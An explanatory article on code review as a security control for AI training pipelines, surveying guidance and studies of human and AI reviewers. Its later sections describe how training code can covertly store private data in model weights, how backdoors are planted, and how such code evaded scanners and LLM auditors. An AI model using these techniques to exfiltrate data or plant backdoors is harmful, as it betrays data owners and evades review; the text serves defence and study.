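# Model code review as a security control: what it can and cannot catch in AI training pipelines

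## What is model code review, and which parts of a training pipeline does it see?

In model code review, someone other than the author examines an AI model's architecture, training code and configuration before anyone uses them. The practice comes from software engineering, where a second programmer commonly reads a change before it is added to the shared code. As a security control, it is used to find designs that would leak confidential data and changes that would let someone corrupt the model.

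Unlike the source code of a payroll program, which sets out what the program will do, a model's source code sets out how to make the model. Much of what the model then does depends on numbers that training produces later. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish architecture code, whose versions developers can track like those of any other software, from the final numbers, which exist only after training.

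### How data and code become a model

The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a finished model: data loading, architecture, loss or reward, optimiser, configuration, libraries, compiler and hardware. To train a fraud detector, for example, a bank starts with several years of card payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent. Data-loading code reads the records, drops the broken ones, converts the rest into numbers (amount, hour, country, type of shop) and passes them on in batches. A batch is a group of inputs that the model processes together, say 256 payments.

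Each batch goes through the model's architecture, a fixed sequence of operations written as code. Most of these operations multiply and add, and the multipliers are the weights, which the model learns in training and which determine its behaviour. Programmers seldom write the operations from scratch. According to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, they use frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, which supply ready-made layers. The framework translates the model code into a computation graph, a network of operations that the data flow through.

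For each payment, the detector produces a probability *p* of fraud. The loss function measures the model's error by comparing *p* with the label. In a common version, the loss for a fraudulent payment is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 for a confident correct answer (*p* = 0.9) and 2.30 for a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.1). The loss for an honest payment is −ln(1 − *p*). The code then averages the loss over the batch. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and learns from the scores, a reward function takes the place of the loss formula. The reward function is code, or sometimes a second model, that scores each attempt.

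The optimiser then changes the weights. In its simplest form it applies one rule to every weight *w*:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number set in the configuration. With a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The program repeats this step for each batch, and after thousands or millions of steps it writes the weights to a file. Long runs also save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a hardware failure. Because large models are expensive to train, developers often start from weights someone else has trained and adjust them on new data, which is called fine-tuning.

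### One change, from edit to launch

Suppose the detector misses too much fraud, so an engineer decides to multiply the loss on every fraudulent payment by ten. In her own copy of the code, she edits the loss function, adds a layer to the architecture, points the configuration at a newer folder of payments, and raises the version number of one library. She submits all of this as one change with a short description. Automatic tests run, and perhaps static analysis, which checks code or a computation graph without running it.

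A colleague opens the change and sees the lines she removed and added, a few unchanged lines around them, her description, and the test results. If she attached a plot of the loss from a short trial run, he sees that too. He can also open the rest of the shared code. He may ask why she chose ten, request a correction, and eventually approve the change.

The reviewer usually plays no part in what happens after approving a change. The change is merged into the shared code, and hours or weeks later somebody launches a training job with a command that specifies a version of the code, a configuration and a set of machines. The machines install the libraries, a compiler turns the computations into instructions for the chips, and training begins. When it ends, the team tests the weights and, if the scores are good enough, deploys the model.

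| Part of the pipeline | What the reviewer can read | What stays off the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Loading and filtering code, the name of a folder | The records and their labels |
| Architecture | The layers and their order | The code inside the library's layers |
| Loss or reward | The formula, or the name of a reward model | The weights of the reward model |
| Optimiser | Its name and settings | The library code that carries it out |
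| Configuration | The settings in the file | Values that someone types at launch |
| Randomness | The seed, if the code sets one | The starting weights and the order of the batches |
| Inherited weights | A file name | The numbers in the file |
| Compiler and hardware | At most a version number | The instructions that the chips run |
| Result | Nothing, since training has not begun | The finished weights |

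The length of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The new folder name is one line, but it may replace every example from which the detector learns, and Google considers training data just as important as the architecture code. The new library version is also one line, and it can bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody at the bank wrote. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. The reviewer can see that the seed is 17 but cannot tell by reading it what starting weights it will produce.

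Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations document which parts of a model their secure development practices do not cover. For code review, that record would look much like the right-hand column.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality, for a model, means that its training data, its users' inputs, its weights and its code reach only people entitled to them. Confidentiality can be breached without a break-in, because a model can memorise private passages of its training data and reproduce them for anyone who can query it. Google gives social media posts and proprietary code as examples of what may come out.

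Integrity means that the model behaves as its makers intended and that nobody has tampered with it. *3. Development-time threats*, part of an AI security guide from OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, gives an example that fits the bank, in which a detector passes a fraudulent payment because it is for one specific amount. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the amount. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include it, so the detector's scores look normal.

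An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the reviewed code by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model something unwanted. Inspecting the trained model does not help much either. As OWASP notes, it contains no code in which to look for a backdoor, and people cannot interpret its weights by looking at them. Other backdoors are in code. Google warns about layers that run custom computations, which someone could alter to do harm. If the model's normal behaviour depends on the altered computation, removing the backdoor may require retraining the whole model.

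### Mistakes, poor designs and deliberate changes

Some faults are honest mistakes. OWASP's *1. General controls* mentions a typical one in Python, where a programmer creates a changed copy of a table and forgets to store it. Suppose the engineer at the bank writes a line to remove customers' names. The line produces a new table without names, but the engineer doesn't store it, so training continues with the old one. The program reports no error, and the detector may even score well. OWASP observes that AI teams often neglect automated tests because they take good performance as proof that the code is correct. A reviewer who knows Python has a fair chance of catching the mistake, because the code doesn't match its description.

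A poor design has no such mismatch, because the code does what its author intended and the intention itself is flawed. The bank might train one detector on the payments of several client firms and supply it to all of them, although Google advises that a model trained on one customer's business data should remain exclusive to that customer. Or the training job might have permission to write to the storage that feeds other models, so one corrupted job could poison the next. The reviewer has to question the design as well as the code to catch either problem, and has to know what data the folder names refer to.

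A saboteur wants the reviewer to approve a harmful change. Training pipelines have legitimate uses for operations that read files, which they need to load data, and for operations that send data over a network, which they need to train across many machines. Google points out that an attacker could combine the two to copy credentials or training data out of the system. The change's description and tests, which help a reviewer find honest mistakes, may be part of the deception. A saboteur who expects careful review can also leave the code unchanged and tamper with the data or the inherited weights.

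A deliberate change may come from a supplier. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect model weights from theft, describes a 2018 case in which malicious code entered a popular JavaScript package through a dependency, a piece of outside software the package relied on. Nobody noticed for nearly two months, and by then the code had been downloaded 8 million times. An adversary can also recruit an employee by using a false identity and a story that suits the employee's convictions. RAND notes that people recruited this way often believe their actions are legitimate. A reviewer who has not heard the story might ask what the edit is for.

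### What the guidance asks for

Official and industry guidance broadly favours reviewing model code, but differs on who must review it and whether a change must wait for the reviewer's approval.

The first version of *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends security reviews throughout development, with people accountable for them. A team that works in short cycles might hold one in each cycle. The recommendation does not specify a second person's approval. The NCSC also warns that many practitioners are unaware of the weaknesses of their own algorithms and that data science courses do not always teach security, so a colleague from the same team may be a poor judge of a risky design. This version leaves out reinforcement learning because its workflow is different, so it does not cover the code of reward functions.

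NIST's guidance is more exact. Booth and colleagues give high priority to having a qualified person who took no part in the software's design review it, together with automated checks. They are less strict about the code itself. Each organisation decides whether a person reads it, a tool analyses it, or both, and its policy should cover the code of AI models. The bank could therefore have an independent colleague review the plan for the new loss function, use only a scanner on the edited lines, and still follow the guidance. Booth and colleagues ask for the same evaluation of code whether a person or an AI system wrote it. They mention authorisation by several parties as one option for protecting weights and configuration parameters, alongside encryption and digital signatures. NIST lists this 2024 document as final, along with the general software framework it supplements, version 1.1 from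 February 2022. The document is a starting point that organisations adapt to their own risks, so even the independent design review is a recommendation.

OWASP advises organisations to extend their existing software practices, including code review and static analysis, to AI engineering, and sees no need for a separate framework. For autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, it goes further and recommends that different people write, review and deploy whatever shapes an agent's behaviour after its initial training: reward functions, standing instructions, agent configuration and human feedback data sets. Of all this guidance, that recommendation comes closest to requiring a second person for code that determines what a model learns. The same reasoning applies to loss functions, which also determine what a model learns, although OWASP's list does not name them.

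Google's primer, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, puts more emphasis on other safeguards. Google wants each training job to have access only to the data it needs, and wants developers to keep provenance, a verifiable record of the code, data and settings that produced a model. Both safeguards still work when a reviewer misses something.

The strictest approval rule comes from RAND, which describes five security levels, each for a more capable class of attacker. The second level, which is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, includes NIST's general framework for secure software. This level does not address insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. The third level covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code. Nobody may bypass this rule by using a "force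 submit" function or editing the files directly. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, and several people, including a senior executive, must consent before anyone copies the full weights.

How much training code this covers depends on what "sensitive" means. RAND applies the word to code that can access the weights and to any code or configuration that affects the system's security. Read literally, that includes most training code, since training changes the weights at every step. But at the same level, RAND also wants researchers to reach the weights only through a narrow interface. In one version, one function takes inputs and returns the output of the model's last layer, and another takes the gradients of the loss at that layer and passes them back through the model. The bank engineer's loss function would then run outside the interface, so an edit to it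 might not need any approvals, while an edit to the interface would clearly need two.

This is because the study covers the theft and copying of weights and leaves out the protection of a model's integrity. RAND treats loss code as a theft risk, since an engineer who can run the model with any loss function and read the result can use that access to extract the weights. RAND based the levels on interviews with security and AI experts, who largely agreed on the first two but differed over details of the third. It offers the levels as a benchmark, not a compliance standard.

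In 2024 RAND judged that the fifth security level, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, was out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a standard for it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group behind this work includes staff of AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, and it also aims to counter threats from insiders and suppliers.

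Adding reviewers makes it harder to keep training techniques confidential. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies security levels to the techniques that make one developer's models better than another's. These techniques are in source code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. Requiring two people to approve each change to training code increases the number of people who could pass the design on.

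## How often does code review find security flaws?

Requiring a second person to approve a change helps only if that person notices what is wrong with it. Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice security flaws, mostly in ordinary software such as websites and operating systems. The rates vary widely with the kind of flaw and what the reviewers think their job is.

### Experiments with planted flaws

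In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three well-known kinds, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. No developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of comments is weak evidence of a good review.

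Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether reviewers do better when told to look for security problems. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registers website users. The code had two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break. Neither flaw was unusual, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand each found both.

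| Instructions to the reviewers | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues found that the three instructed groups combined had eight times the uninstructed group's odds of finding a vulnerability. Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, although both checklists included questions about the planted flaws. More than half of the reviewers given the shorter checklist still missed the password in the log.

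The uninstructed reviewers mostly said they had been thinking about something else, such as the structure of the code, or had overlooked the line. Some lacked the knowledge, and three did not think finding the MD5 flaw was their responsibility. The one person who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about card numbers in logs.

These rates probably do not carry over exactly to a workplace. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish it, and nobody could have known the code beforehand because it wasn't from a real project. A colleague of the bank engineer would know the fraud detector's code better but might have ten other changes to review.

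In a separate experiment, 146 participants, most of them developers, reviewed code that didn't check its input properly. They found the flaw far more easily when the code showed an obvious way to attack it. Warning them to look for the flaw also helped, but many still missed it when the code showed no familiar attack. This is discouraging for training code, because many attacks on it are unfamiliar to the people who write and review it.

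### What reviewers missed in a real project

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied eight years of reviews of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They searched the reviewers' comments for security terms and confirmed 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw. They then traced flaws in the project's bug tracker back to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 reviews in which someone had approved such a change.

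The researchers collected the two groups of flaws by different methods, and neither group includes flaws that nobody has yet discovered, so the data do not show that reviewers caught 58% of the flaws. The comparison between kinds of flaw is more informative.

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
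| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Accepting input without proper checks | 9 | 72 |
| Weak control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Accepting data without verifying its authenticity | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers did well when a few lines were enough to reveal the mistake, and badly when they would have had to run the code or understand much more of the system. In the bank's pipeline, a call to an unsafe file-loading function would be a flaw of the first kind. A folder name that brings in another client's payments would be closer to the second, because the line looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the folder contains.

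Paul and colleagues also looked for features of a review that were associated with catching a flaw. The strongest was the number of directories the change touched; the more there were, the more likely reviewers were to miss the flaw. Reviewers did better on files for which they had done a large share of the earlier reviews, and with authors when the two often reviewed each other's work. The odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times higher when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because people read fixes more suspiciously.

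Developers who had reviewed more changes were slightly less likely to catch a flaw, perhaps because of fatigue or haste, or because security is a separate skill. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. RAND's rule that two people must approve each update to sensitive code still stops one person from acting alone, but the second approver may not read the update carefully.

Longer reviews caught more flaws, though this may be partly because finding a flaw prolongs the review while the author fixes it. All of these findings are associations from a single project. Still, they suggest keeping changes small, sending them to reviewers who know the files, and telling those reviewers to look for security problems, all of which take little effort.

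### How a static-analysis rule works

Static analysis applies the same check to every file, so it can make up for some of reviewers' lapses of attention. *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, presents 11 rules for code that uses machine-learning libraries. Semgrep searches source code for patterns, and each rule describes one pattern.

One of the rules concerns random numbers in PyTorch. Developers often alter training examples at random, for instance by cropping each image in a different place, so that the model does not come to depend on accidental details. The random numbers come from a generator, which keeps an internal state, computes a number from it and moves on to the next state. Two generators that start in the same state therefore produce the same numbers. In some versions of PyTorch this leads to a bug:

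1. The main program uses NumPy, a library for numerical work, whose random-number generator is in some state S.
2. To load data faster, PyTorch starts several worker processes, say four. Each one inherits state S.
3. Each worker fetches a different image and asks NumPy for a random position at which to crop it. All four start from S, so all four receive the same answer, say 19.
4. For the next four images the workers again receive the same answer, say 4.

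The same crops repeat across different images, so the model trains on less varied data than its author intended. The program reports no error. A human reviewer would have trouble noticing the problem, because the line that generates a random number looks ordinary, the number of workers is often set in another file, and the library copies the random state internally.

The Semgrep rule matches any call to `np.random.randint` inside the `__getitem__` method, which returns one training example, of a class based on PyTorch's `Dataset`. `np.random.randint` is NumPy's function for random whole numbers. The class and method can also contain other code. For each match, Semgrep prints a warning with advice to use the random number generators built into Python or PyTorch.

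Because the rule matches a pattern in the text, it can miss the bug or warn about correct code. It misses the bug if the programmer uses `np.random.normal` instead of `randint`, or if `__getitem__` calls a helper function that contains the `randint` line. Newer versions of PyTorch have fixed the bug, but the rule does not check the version, so it also warns about code that works correctly.

Five of the other ten rules flag code that might let an attacker run arbitrary code, mostly through Python's pickle format. Many programs save models and data as pickle files, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens them. The remaining rules cover matters such as unsafe parsing and processes that fail to wait for one another. None of the 11 checks whether a loss function computes what its author says or whether an architecture mixes data from different users. Detecting such mixing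 requires reasoning about the whole computation graph, which a search for suspicious lines does not involve.

### What a scan of 3.5 million files found

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems, ran the Trail of Bits rules and Semgrep's standard Python rules on Meta Kaggle for Code, a collection of almost 140 gigabytes of code from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. The team analysed about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that users had run between April 2020 and August 2023. It also used TruffleHog to search for passwords and access keys and test whether they still worked.

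The most common risk was loading saved objects unsafely. The team counted more than 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through popular libraries. Programmers had imported the pickle module directly almost 5,000 times and had imported ONNX, a safer format for saving models, nine times. TruffleHog found more than 140 different working credentials in plain text, for services including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. Some files also misspelled library names, such as `panda` for `pandas`, and attackers sometimes publish malicious packages under such misspellings.

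The team found no models loaded from sources that an attacker could easily hijack, and none of the web addresses in the code had a known link to malware. NVIDIA also cautions that an attacker could probably exploit only some of the findings, and that a rule set with many rules about loading will produce many findings about loading. Many of the files are successive versions of the same work. Competition code is also more careless than product code, although a similar scan of more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub turned up the full range of problems again.

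The scan gives a fair idea of which simple mistakes are common, but not of how often reviewers would catch them, since no reviewers took part. Almost all the findings concern the software around the model. A rule can detect an access key or an unsafe loading function regardless of the model's purpose.

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, by Anley, describes what the British security company NCC Group looks for when it examines such systems. The first principle is that a model file can contain code, so an auditor should find every place where a program loads a model and check who controls the file name or web address. Pickle is the best-known danger, but the Keras framework also lets a model include layers made of custom functions, which can run when the file is opened.

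The auditor should also check the servers that divide training among several machines. According to Anley, some of them accept connections from anyone by default and run whatever computations they receive, on the assumption that the network is private. That assumption is often wrong, because companies tend to keep training machines and live services in the same cloud environment. Finally, the auditor should check outside libraries, notebooks and any credentials stored in the code. Auditors usually find these problems in a configuration file or a loading function, without having to assess the model's mathematics.

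### AI systems as reviewers

Automated review can now use large language models as well as fixed patterns. These models can read a change, look up related code and explain what seems wrong, and their performance has changed quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview version of GitHub's AI reviewer in early 2025 on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code containing hundreds of documented flaws. The tool produced fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling or style. It read 878 files of one large C program and made no comments.

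By 2026 the commercial tools were much better, though they sometimes blocked a vulnerable change without identifying the vulnerability. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reviewers on 31 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review, that had introduced a vulnerability or left one open. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial product, blocked 24 but named the actual vulnerability in only 16. PRGuard, the researchers' own system, blocked 22 and named the vulnerability in 22 when it ran on DeepSeek's open model.

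In one case, a change would have let users of one project reach another project's data. A reviewer blocked it, but for an unrelated problem with how it displayed secret values. The author could have fixed that problem and resubmitted the change with the access flaw still in it.

The AI reviewers had some of the same difficulties as the people who reviewed Chromium OS. In 14 of the 31 cases the vulnerability was a missing check, so there was no bad line to flag. CodeRabbit blocked nine of these but identified the missing check in only three. It identified none of the seven vulnerabilities for which the evidence lay outside the changed files, compared with 16 of the other 24. CodeQL, a conventional static analyser, found none of the vulnerabilities, although its rules applied to 21 of the cases. The comparison probably overstates PRGuard's advantage, because an earlier run of the same system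 had discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities.

False alarms matter as much as correct detections. To measure them, Chen and colleagues prepared 50 harmless changes, each a fully repaired version of a vulnerable one. PRGuard wrongly blocked four or five of the 50, depending on the underlying model. CodeRabbit reviewed only six and blocked none, but six is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

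An 8% error rate can still make most objections mistaken, because most changes are harmless. On a larger set of 63 vulnerable changes, the DeepSeek version of PRGuard blocked 49, or 78%. If 10 of every 1,000 changes contained a vulnerability, at those rates it would block about 8 of the 10 vulnerable changes and about 79 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten of its objections would be mistaken. The real proportion may be lower, since the repaired changes all involved security-sensitive code and everyday edits should look less suspicious.

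AI agents have also become good at searching whole codebases for vulnerabilities, which is a different task from judging a single change. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) surveyed the published evidence in *SoK* and concluded that by October 2025 agents had found, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Within months, openly available models matched them at finding and confirming vulnerabilities. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more were found several times as often as before. Human reviewers had presumably missed many of those bugs for years.

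AI-generated reports still vary in accuracy. Lbath and colleagues found that the best systems were about as precise as experts, while maintainers of some projects received many invalid reports. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by the share of reports that prove correct, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a system has missed in real software. A high score therefore does not show that the remaining code is safe.

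In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), eight leading models raised many false alarms when they read the source code of five test applications, but the researchers' own method of reading source code found more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools had found, but that their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in February 2026 that a person still had to filter and assess the findings.

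### More code for the same reviewers

AI also writes much of the code that now awaits review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that GitHub counted more than 17 million pull requests from AI agents in June 2026. It also cites a study of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, a company that sells tools for analysing developers' work. When the developers' organisations used AI most, the median time a change spent in review was 441.5% higher than when they used it least, and 31.3% more changes were merged without any review.

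Other measurements show a smaller effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower. Even when each AI-written change is quick to review, there can be too many for reviewers to handle.

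Developers mostly report a heavier load. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who compared their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 60% said they more often received changes that were too large (13% said less often), 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to (19% less often), and 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain their own changes (26% less often). These are opinions from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part, but they describe larger changes and less time for each, the conditions in which the Chromium OS reviewers missed more flaws.

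Giving reviewers an AI assistant has not removed the pressure. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are quicker to adopt such tools. Several developers told Newman and colleagues that they used to read a careful colleague's work less closely than a beginner's. Knowing that a colleague is careful is of little use when they can't tell how much of the change that colleague has read, and one reviewer now checks every change as closely as an intern's.

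## Can a reviewer see that training code will store private data in the model?

Training code can copy private data into a model's weights even when every line looks like ordinary machine learning. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) built several versions of such code and measured how much data each could store.

In one attack scenario, a company uses an outside supplier's code to train a model on confidential data. The code runs on an isolated machine, so it cannot send anything over a network, and the supplier never sees the data or the training run. The company checks the model's accuracy and releases the model if the score is good. The supplier then gets a copy of the model, or just query access, and recovers some of the training data. Isolation does not prevent this, because the data leave the machine inside the finished model.

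### Data in the low-order bits of the weights

In these experiments, each weight was a 32-bit number. The first bits set its sign and approximate size, while the last bits barely change its value, like the final digits of 0.73194265. Models rarely need that much precision. In the simplest method, training finishes normally, and the supplier's code then overwrites the last bits of each weight with compressed training data. Anyone who has the model file and knows the scheme can read the data back without errors.

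The capacity is easy to calculate:

capacity in bits = number of weights × bits overwritten per weight

Suppose the bank's fraud detector has one million weights and the code overwrites only the last bit of each. The detector then stores one million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A 16-digit card number takes 54 bits, so the detector can hold about 18,500 card numbers. A language model with 7 billion weights could store 875 megabytes in the same way, enough for about 130 million card numbers.

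Song and colleagues replaced 22 of the 32 bits in each weight of a model that classified newsgroup posts. The model had 2.6 million weights, so this gave them 57 million bits, which held about 70% of the training documents in compressed form. The model's accuracy stayed at about 80.6%.

A reviewer would see an extra step between the end of training and the saving of the file. Legitimate steps occur there too, such as rounding the weights to make the file smaller, but rounding needs only the weights. The reviewer should ask why the code that saves the model reads the training records. Even if nobody asks, the company can destroy data hidden in the weights' low-order bits by replacing those bits with random values, which does not affect the model's performance.

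### Data in the loss function

Developers often add a regularisation term to the loss function to discourage the model from fitting accidental details of its training data. A common one is λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …), where *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the model's weights and the developer chooses λ. Large weights increase this term, so the optimiser keeps the weights small.

Song and colleagues wrote a term that looks similar but has a different effect. It subtracts λ|*r*| from the loss, where *r* is the correlation between the weights and a list of private values, such as the brightness of each pixel in some training images. The optimiser can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening the correlation. Over thousands of steps, the weights become strongly correlated with the pixel values, and the supplier can later rescale them into approximate pictures. Another version stores one bit in the sign of each weight,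 positive for 1 and negative for 0, and adds a penalty wherever the sign is wrong.

In the code, either version is one more loss term with a coefficient. The penalty on signs is especially close to normal practice, because a standard regularisation term also penalises the absolute size of the weights. A reviewer can identify both versions by their inputs. Ordinary regularisation needs only the weights, so the reviewer should ask why this term also reads raw data.

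If the loss function uses a list of numbers besides the model's current weights, the reviewer has to trace where the list comes from. It could contain private values passed in from another file under a neutral name. But the list alone is not proof of sabotage, because developers fine-tuning a model sometimes add a term that keeps the new weights close to the original ones, which requires a stored list of the original weights.

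### Data in the labels of synthetic examples

A supplier who can only query the model, as a customer of an online service would, cannot read its weights. For this case, Song and colleagues changed the data preparation and left the architecture, loss and optimiser unchanged.

Flipping or cropping training images, known as data augmentation, leaves their labels unchanged. The supplier's code instead generates meaningless images and gives them labels that encode private data, one bit per label in a two-class model. The model memorises these examples while it learns its real task. The supplier later regenerates the images, submits them to the trained model, and reads the private data from its answers.

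Hiding data this way takes many synthetic examples. A greyscale face of 50 by 50 pixels, at 4 bits per pixel, needs 10,000. Song and colleagues used 170,000 synthetic examples, three times the number of real ones, to hide 17 faces. An unexpectedly large data set in the training log could therefore be a sign of hidden data.

The code is harder to judge because generating examples is often legitimate. The bank might create artificial frauds because real ones are rare, but it would label them all as fraud. Similarly, a flipped photograph keeps the label of the original. The reviewer should ask why the code generates these examples and what determines their labels.

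All the methods used the same model, which had about 460,000 weights and classified faces from the FaceScrub collection as male or female. Ordinary training gave it an accuracy of 97.44%.

| Hiding place | Number of face images | Average error per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 low-order bits per weight | Room for about 460, uncompressed | 0 | −0.11 |
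| Correlation with the weights | About 200 | 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Signs of the weights | 25 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Labels of synthetic examples | 17 | 11.4 | −0.50 |

Hiding data lowered accuracy more on harder tasks. When the model had to recognise 530 people, hiding 44 images in synthetic labels lowered accuracy by 3.72 percentage points. The sign method lowered accuracy by 0.58 points when it hid 56 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects, and by about one point when it hid the opening words of 180 film reviews. A company might not notice even the larger losses, because it has no version of the supplier's code without the hidden storage to compare against.

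Inspecting the trained weights helps detect some of these methods. Correlating the weights with pixels gives them an unusual distribution. The sign method concentrates them around zero, but so does some ordinary regularisation. Adding synthetic examples leaves no visible difference in the weights, because the training itself is normal.

### Whether reviewers notice

Song and colleagues warned that people reading the code might not recognise its purpose, but they did not test this with reviewers. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*. They gave 30 final-year software engineering students a project that trained a face classifier, and graded them mainly on how well the classifier performed. One function appeared to set the starting weights, but it also copied training images into some of them and stopped the optimiser from changing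 those weights.

Five students tried to inspect the code, and one found the fault with the help of a review tool based on a large language model. (The study's headline figure is that 93.3% missed it, but 29 of 30 is 96.7%.) The students knew little about deep learning and had not been told to look for security problems, so the experiment mainly shows that people run supplied code without reading it. Five readers are too few to show how often a careful reviewer would find the fault.

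A reviewer who opened the function could have noticed that it used the contents of the training images to set starting weights. Such code usually draws random numbers and needs to know only the size of each layer. The function also froze scattered rows within a layer. Developers often freeze weights during fine-tuning, but they normally freeze whole layers.

In the only published test, automated reviewers did not recognise code that stores private data in a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes code that comes with a downloaded model and makes the model memorise secrets, such as access keys, while a company fine-tunes it on its own machines. Four scanning tools, including Semgrep, produced no alerts. Li and colleagues then ran 20 audits with Gemini 3 Pro and 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none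 identified the code's purpose.

The models did notice that the code was unusual. One typical report rated its handling of gradients, the slopes the optimiser uses, as a high risk, but only because it might spoil training. The prompt had asked about security vulnerabilities, damage to data or weights, and departures from normal PyTorch practice, but not whether the code could make the model memorise private data. Human reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues did much better once they knew what to look for, and AI reviewers might too. Li and colleagues accept that a person might discover the theft by manually tracing the flow of data through the code.

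Some attacks leave no trace in the training code. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes compromised supporting software that, after training ends, hides the developer's confidential training settings in the released weights. An attacker can also prepare pretrained weights to capture the data that someone later uses to fine-tune them.

### Removing data that review has missed

Processing the weights before release destroys some hidden data. Kim and colleagues found that data in low-order bits did not survive rounding the weights to 8 bits, deleting some of them, or fine-tuning, but images hidden with their own method were still recognisable after 8-bit rounding. Deleting 30% of the weights removed some colour from these images but left outlines and facial features, and twenty further passes of fine-tuning added only noise.

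They also report that the altered weights were statistically close to normal ones, which holds for two of their three data sets. On the third, the standard deviation of the weights fell from 0.214 to 0.106, a drop that a company with a few clean models for comparison might well notice.

*Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a special round of fine-tuning just before a model leaves a protected environment. In tests on medical data against two earlier ways of hiding images in a model, this reduced what the model had memorised while largely preserving its performance. The defence has not been tried against Kim and colleagues' method, which came later.

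Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a computation, addresses memorisation more directly. In Li and colleagues' tests, it stopped the theft completely but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malicious model code runs in the same program as the protection and could switch it off. Unintentional errors in private training can also weaken it.

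### Altered designs in federated learning

Several banks might want to train a fraud detector together without showing one another their payments. In federated learning, a central server sends each participant the current model. The participant uses its own data to calculate how the weights should change and returns only this update. The server combines the updates and starts another round. The data stay with the participants, but whoever controls the server can choose a model whose updates reveal them.

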